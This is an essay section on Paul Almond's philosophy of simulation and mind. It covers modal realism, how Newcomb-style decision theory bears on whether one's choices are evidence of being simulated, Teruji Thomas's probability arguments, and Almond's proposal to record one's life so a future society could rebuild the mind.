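After dealing with objections in Part 4 of the series, Almond hoped to extend the theory from minds to the whole of reality in Part 5. The list of essays at Reducing Suffering has Part 4 as *The Cosmological Many-Interpretations View* and Part 7 as *Convergence on the Mathematical Universe*. Parts 5 and 6 are called *Cryptic Ontology* and *Further Justification*.

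Almond had already described the wider view in the 2009 thread. If every reading of a wall that yields a mind is correct, Almond reasoned, then any object that some algorithm could pick out must exist too, because it would be a strange form of dualism to apply this rule only to minds. Almond compared this with Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which worlds assemble out of scattered dust, but thought Egan's characters would lose a huge amount of measure in the process.

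An interpretation can also use very little data, or none. Almond argued that algorithms applied to nothing would still describe objects, so a physical world would have to exist even if we assumed only logic. loqi replied that any definition of physical existence seemed to require a physical world, and did not see how probabilities could come from a theory in which every interpretation is correct. Almond answered by appealing to measure. But if finders can work without data, a mind's measure no longer depends only on the machine that runs it, because some finders would produce the same mind without any machine.

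## Whether other worlds or present choices change the odds of being simulated

Almond came to think that anything an algorithm could pick out exists, which would mean that reality contains far more simulated observers than anyone will ever build. He denied that this makes us more likely to be among them. Commenting on LessWrong as PaulAlmond, he argued that modal realism, the view that all possible worlds exist as truly as ours does, has no bearing on the probability that you are in a simulation, or in any other situation. He called this the Principle of Modal Realism Equivalence. He allowed that there might be good philosophical reasons to believe or reject modal realism, and said he had asserted the principle as a rule to give people something well defined to argue about.

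### Many worlds or one

Almond used the same idea to defend Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. He began with every universe whose entire history could be formally described. One of these is yours, but you don't know which. A simpler hypothesis specifies less, so it holds in a larger share of these universes and is more likely to be true of yours. Almond added that it doesn't matter whether you think of your universe as the only real one or just the one you live in.

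The reasoning might apply to simulations as follows. Suppose 1,000 possible universes fit everything you know. Each contains one person in your situation, and that person is simulated in 900 of them. Your chance of being simulated is 90% if only one of these universes exists and you have no reason to favour any of them. It is still 90% if they all exist and you could be in any of them.

But this example works only because every universe contains exactly one person in your situation. Suppose instead that universe A contains one such person, who is unsimulated, while universe B contains one unsimulated person and 99 simulated ones. If only one universe exists and you think A and B equally likely, your chance of being simulated is half of 99%, or 49.5%. If both exist, as modal realism implies, and all 101 people count equally, the chance rises to 99/101, or 98%.

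Almond could restore the principle by changing either calculation. If only one universe exists, you could treat B as a hundred times as likely as A, because a hundred times as many people in it might be you. Both answers are then 98%. If both universes exist, you could instead give A and B equal total weight and divide each universe's weight among its inhabitants, which makes both answers 49.5%. The principle is compatible with either method, so it doesn't determine how likely you are to be simulated.

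A further difficulty is that, if all possible worlds exist, they presumably contain infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated people. In *Simulation Expectation* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas assumes a finite number of people because reasoning from frequencies runs into serious problems in infinite populations. Bostrom's method of measuring densities inside a growing sphere doesn't help here, because separate possible worlds share no space in which to draw the sphere. Almond would need his idea of measure to compare simulated and unsimulated people at all.

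### Newcomb's problem

Almond also asked whether your own choices could affect how likely you should think it is that you are simulated. The answer depends on a dispute in decision theory that philosophers usually introduce with Newcomb's problem. In the version Reuben Stern describes in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, there is a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. A remarkably successful predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

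If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best news about the world, whether or not it causes the good outcome, so they take only the opaque box. Causal decision theorists take both, because the money is already in place and the second box always adds $1,000. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that both kinds of theorist look for the act with the best range of outcomes, but causal decision theorists hold fixed whatever they can't control.

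Almond defended evidential decision theory, with qualifications, in *On Causation and Correlation*. On LessWrong, Almond suggested that the word "choosing" may mislead us. When you pick up a glass, it might be better to describe your choice as "finding out" that you were predisposed to pick it up. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box would then reveal a predisposition you already had when the predictor made her prediction. The predisposition causes both the prediction and the choice, so the choice doesn't have to affect the past.

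Almond proposed an experiment to make this less abstract. A volunteer wears brain-monitoring equipment and sits in front of two buttons, one for taking a single box and one for taking both. A message warns that a decision is imminent, and a computer begins looking for signs of which button the volunteer is about to press. A few seconds later, it fills two virtual boxes according to its prediction and tells the volunteer to choose at once. Almond didn't know how accurate the predictions could be, but thought some people might have "a worrying experience".

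Evidential decision theory can also seem foolish when an action and a bad outcome share a cause. Suppose a gene makes people want to smoke and separately gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Refusing a cigarette would be evidence that you lack the gene, but it wouldn't protect you. A defender can reply that once you have noticed your craving, you already have evidence of the gene, and smoking adds nothing to it. The same reply weakens any attempt to infer from your own decisions whether you are simulated. If you already know how strongly people like you want to run simulations, you may learn very little from the final decision to run them.

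### Deciding to run simulations

Other writers have answered the title question of Almond's essay *Can you retroactively put yourself in a computer simulation?* with the following argument, which may differ from Almond's own.

Suppose humanity decides to run a vast number of simulations of people like us, who can't tell that they are simulated. The decision causes those simulations to exist but has no effect on what other civilisations have already done. It is still evidence about them, because it shows what at least one civilisation like ours chooses. If most such civilisations run simulations, Bostrom's second alternative is false, and most people in our position may well be simulated. We should therefore become more confident that we are simulated, even though our decision has no effect on whether we are.

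For example, suppose that 99% of people in your position are simulated if civilisations commonly run simulations, and 1% if they don't, and that you think the two cases are equally likely. Your chance of being simulated is then 50%. If our decision is nine times as likely in the first case as in the second, learning of it raises the odds that simulations are common to nine to one, and your chance of being simulated to about 89%.

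You can accept all this without accepting evidential decision theory. Evidential and causal decision theory diverge here only when somebody cares about being simulated. If you hope that simulators will give you an afterlife, an evidential decision theorist can say that you have a reason to run simulations, because doing so is evidence that you are simulated. A causal decision theorist can agree about the evidence but will see no reason there to run simulations, since running them can't make you simulated if you aren't already.

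People who fear being simulated can use the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020), the philosopher Preston Greene connects the chance that our civilisation will run many ancestor-simulations with the chance that we are in one, and considers the danger that someone will switch ours off. As Thomas recounts, Jenkins suggested in 2006 that simulators would probably end a simulation when the people inside learned to build their own, to avoid nested simulations. This also gives a causal decision theorist a reason not to build simulations, because if we are simulated, building them might itself prompt the shutdown.

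The LessWrong post *Simulation argument meets decision theory* has a case in which the evidence is much stronger. A woman stands at a computer with two buttons, marked "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer creates a thousand identical copies of her, and each faces what looks like the same choice. The payoffs are:

| Who you are | Press "sim" | Press "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 1 | 0.9 |
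| A copy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Everyone cares only about her own payoff. You get 0.1 more by pressing "sim", whether you are the original or a copy, so a causal decision theorist presses it. But identical copies choose as the original does. If you press "sim", you learn that a thousand copies exist and that you have one chance in 1,001 of being the original, so you should expect about 0.2. If you press "not sim", you learn that there are no copies and that you will get 0.9. An evidential decision theorist therefore presses "not sim", even though pressing it never causes anyone to be the original.

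### The dispute on LessWrong

Civilisations are not identical copies, and LessWrong members disagreed about how much a civilisation can learn from its own decisions about whether it is simulated. The dispute began when a member proposed building simulations whose inhabitants would live, die and then move to a long and pleasant afterlife inside the same program. The inhabitants would be new people, so nobody would have to reconstruct the dead. The proposer thought that the more progress we made, the more reason we would have to believe that someone had already done this for us. The proposer imagined a reader whose confidence in being simulated rises to 20% when humanity has built the simulations, 50% when it switches them on, and 95% if nearly all of them produce simulations of their own.

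The proposer compared this with Calvinism, in which some believers try to live like people God has chosen to save, even though they think God chose long ago and their conduct can't change his choice.

A critic answered that our world is either simulated or not, and that nothing we do can change which. Another member replied that the claim was about what we can infer from our behaviour, not what it causes. The critic also objected that we know of only one civilisation, which is too few to show what civilisations usually do. The defender agreed that the evidence was weak. But weak evidence can still shift a probability slightly, so the objection is no reason to ignore it altogether.

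The critic then asked whether making video games is evidence that we are characters in one. This comparison weakens the argument less than it first appears to, because the characters in our games don't seem to have experiences like ours. Building simulations of conscious people would be much stronger evidence that we are simulated, because it would show that such simulations are possible and that somebody wants to make them.

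One participant argued that we have some power over our status. On this view, a person exists as a set of copies that make the same important decisions, and nobody can tell which copy they are. If the original later creates more simulated copies, it becomes more likely that the person was simulated all along. The critic replied that imperfect copies might decide differently, and that being unsure which copy you are doesn't let you turn an unsimulated person into a simulated one. The participant conceded that no single copy can change its own status, which reduces the argument to a claim about evidence.

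Another member's example shows how easy it is to confuse the two. You expect to lose your job tomorrow unless an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance occurs, so you make millions of simulations of yourself as you are today and have the event occur in all of them. Almost everyone with your present memories will keep their job, so you should apparently expect to keep yours, but the original, who ran the program, is still almost certain to lose it. Almond's measure could also weaken your reason for expecting to keep the job. With a million copies, each having a millionth of the original's weight, you would have about an even chance of being the original.

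### Thomas on simulations in your own world

Thomas thinks that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, but denies that finding or running simulations necessarily makes this even more likely. To argue that you are probably simulated, he first supposes that you are not, because only then is your evidence directly about the bottom level of reality. Suppose that, if you are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody simulates people like you and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.1 × 100, or ten to one.

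Thomas proves that your odds of being simulated must be at least as high as this expected ratio, provided you have no other relevant evidence. If the possibility that you are unsimulated and nobody runs simulations has a weight of nine, then the possibility that you are unsimulated but simulations exist has a weight of one. In the second case there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one, so the possibility that you are simulated has a weight of 100. Your odds of being simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or a chance of about 91%, even though simulations probably don't exist if you are unsimulated.

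Greene and Bostrom have both claimed that if you discover a laboratory running many simulations, or are about to run them yourself, you should be confident that you are simulated. Thomas answers that new evidence raises the odds only if simulated people are more likely to come across it than unsimulated people are. He adds, crediting Lewis, that most simulations probably don't contain simulations of their own.

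Almond imagines a bottom-level world that runs 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs 100 more, and the process stops there. There are 10,101 worlds in total, and 10,000 of them, or 99%, contain no simulations. If every world has the same number of people, your odds of being simulated start at 10,100 to one. Once you learn that your world runs simulations, you can rule out those 10,000, so you must be in the bottom-level world or one of the first 100 simulations. The odds then fall to 100 to one.

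The direction of the change depends on what you believed beforehand, as two variations on Thomas's example show. If simulators never let the people inside run simulations, anyone who really runs one must be unsimulated. Suppose instead that you gave Thomas's arrangement of worlds one chance in a million on the assumption that you were unsimulated, and otherwise expected no simulations at all. Finding the laboratory would then sharply raise your odds of being simulated.

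| What you believed before | Chance of being simulated before | Chance after finding simulations in your world |
|---|---|---|
| 100 simulations exist, each running 100 more | 99.99% | 99% |
| 100 simulations exist, none running any | 99% | 0% |
| One chance in a million of the first arrangement, otherwise no simulations | 1% | 99% |

You learn from the discovery that simulations exist, which can raise your odds of being simulated, and that you live in a world that runs them, which can lower those odds. The argument for putting yourself in a simulation includes only the first effect. For my earlier nine-to-one calculation, I would have had to assume that simulated and unsimulated people are equally likely to make the decision.

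Thomas also points out that a laboratory full of computers may only appear to be running simulations. Simulators could fake that appearance using few resources, but it is not obvious that simulated people would see it more often than unsimulated people, so seeing it might be evidence for or against being simulated.

### Recording your life for a later society

The argument is stronger for the archives that Almond recommended in *Indirect Mind Uploading*. If a later society uses your records to rebuild you, its simulated versions of you will remember making those records, so making them doesn't suggest that you are the original. To use figures that Almond never gave, suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a society will run a thousand such versions of each person who leaves an archive, and that nobody else will be simulated. The expected ratio of simulated versions to originals is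 then one to one for people who leave archives. On Thomas's reasoning, your chance of being simulated is at least 50% if you make an archive and zero if you don't. Recording your life would cause the later simulations, but it wouldn't turn you from an original into a copy.

Almond could not say how much information the rebuilders would need. Besides a diary, Almond (2006) suggests keeping copies of emails, audio recordings, and video from your point of view and from cameras around you. An ambitious person could add pulse readings, a DNA sample and occasional brain scans. The scans could rule out minds whose brains would have produced different results, though they wouldn't capture enough detail to copy a brain.

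Almond offers another thought experiment to those who think the rebuilt mind would be nothing like them. He imagines a person whose mind is consistent with having said everything you said for years, with the same tone of voice and the same pauses, and with having made all your gestures, perhaps even your movements in your sleep. Almond thinks this person would be so similar to you that creating them might count as continuing your mind.

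This argument supports similarity better than survival. Recordings can't easily distinguish between minds that behave alike but differ in their unexpressed thoughts. A later society could also build two equally good versions, and Almond's test gives no reason to call one of them you and the other a copy. He concludes more cautiously that there "may be good grounds" for regarding yourself as still alive. Turchin's *Digital Immortality* (2018) develops the idea into a practical protocol, and likewise makes immortality depend on a solution to the problem of personal identity that allows for copies.

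Almond warns that you would have to rely on somebody in the future making the effort to rebuild you. Your archive would also contain private details that people might misuse during your lifetime, so Almond proposes encrypting it so strongly that only much faster future computers could decrypt it. Encryption would also delay access to other people's secrets, but Almond acknowledges that those who appear in your recordings may not want their conversations and habits sent into the future at all.

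Almond advises against editing the archive to improve the person who comes back, because the rebuilders would look for the most plausible mind behind the records, and false or missing records could lead them to one you didn't intend. You also couldn't choose the rebuilders, who might be sadists with an interest in the twenty-first century. Almond warns war criminals that a future society could bring them back to stand trial.
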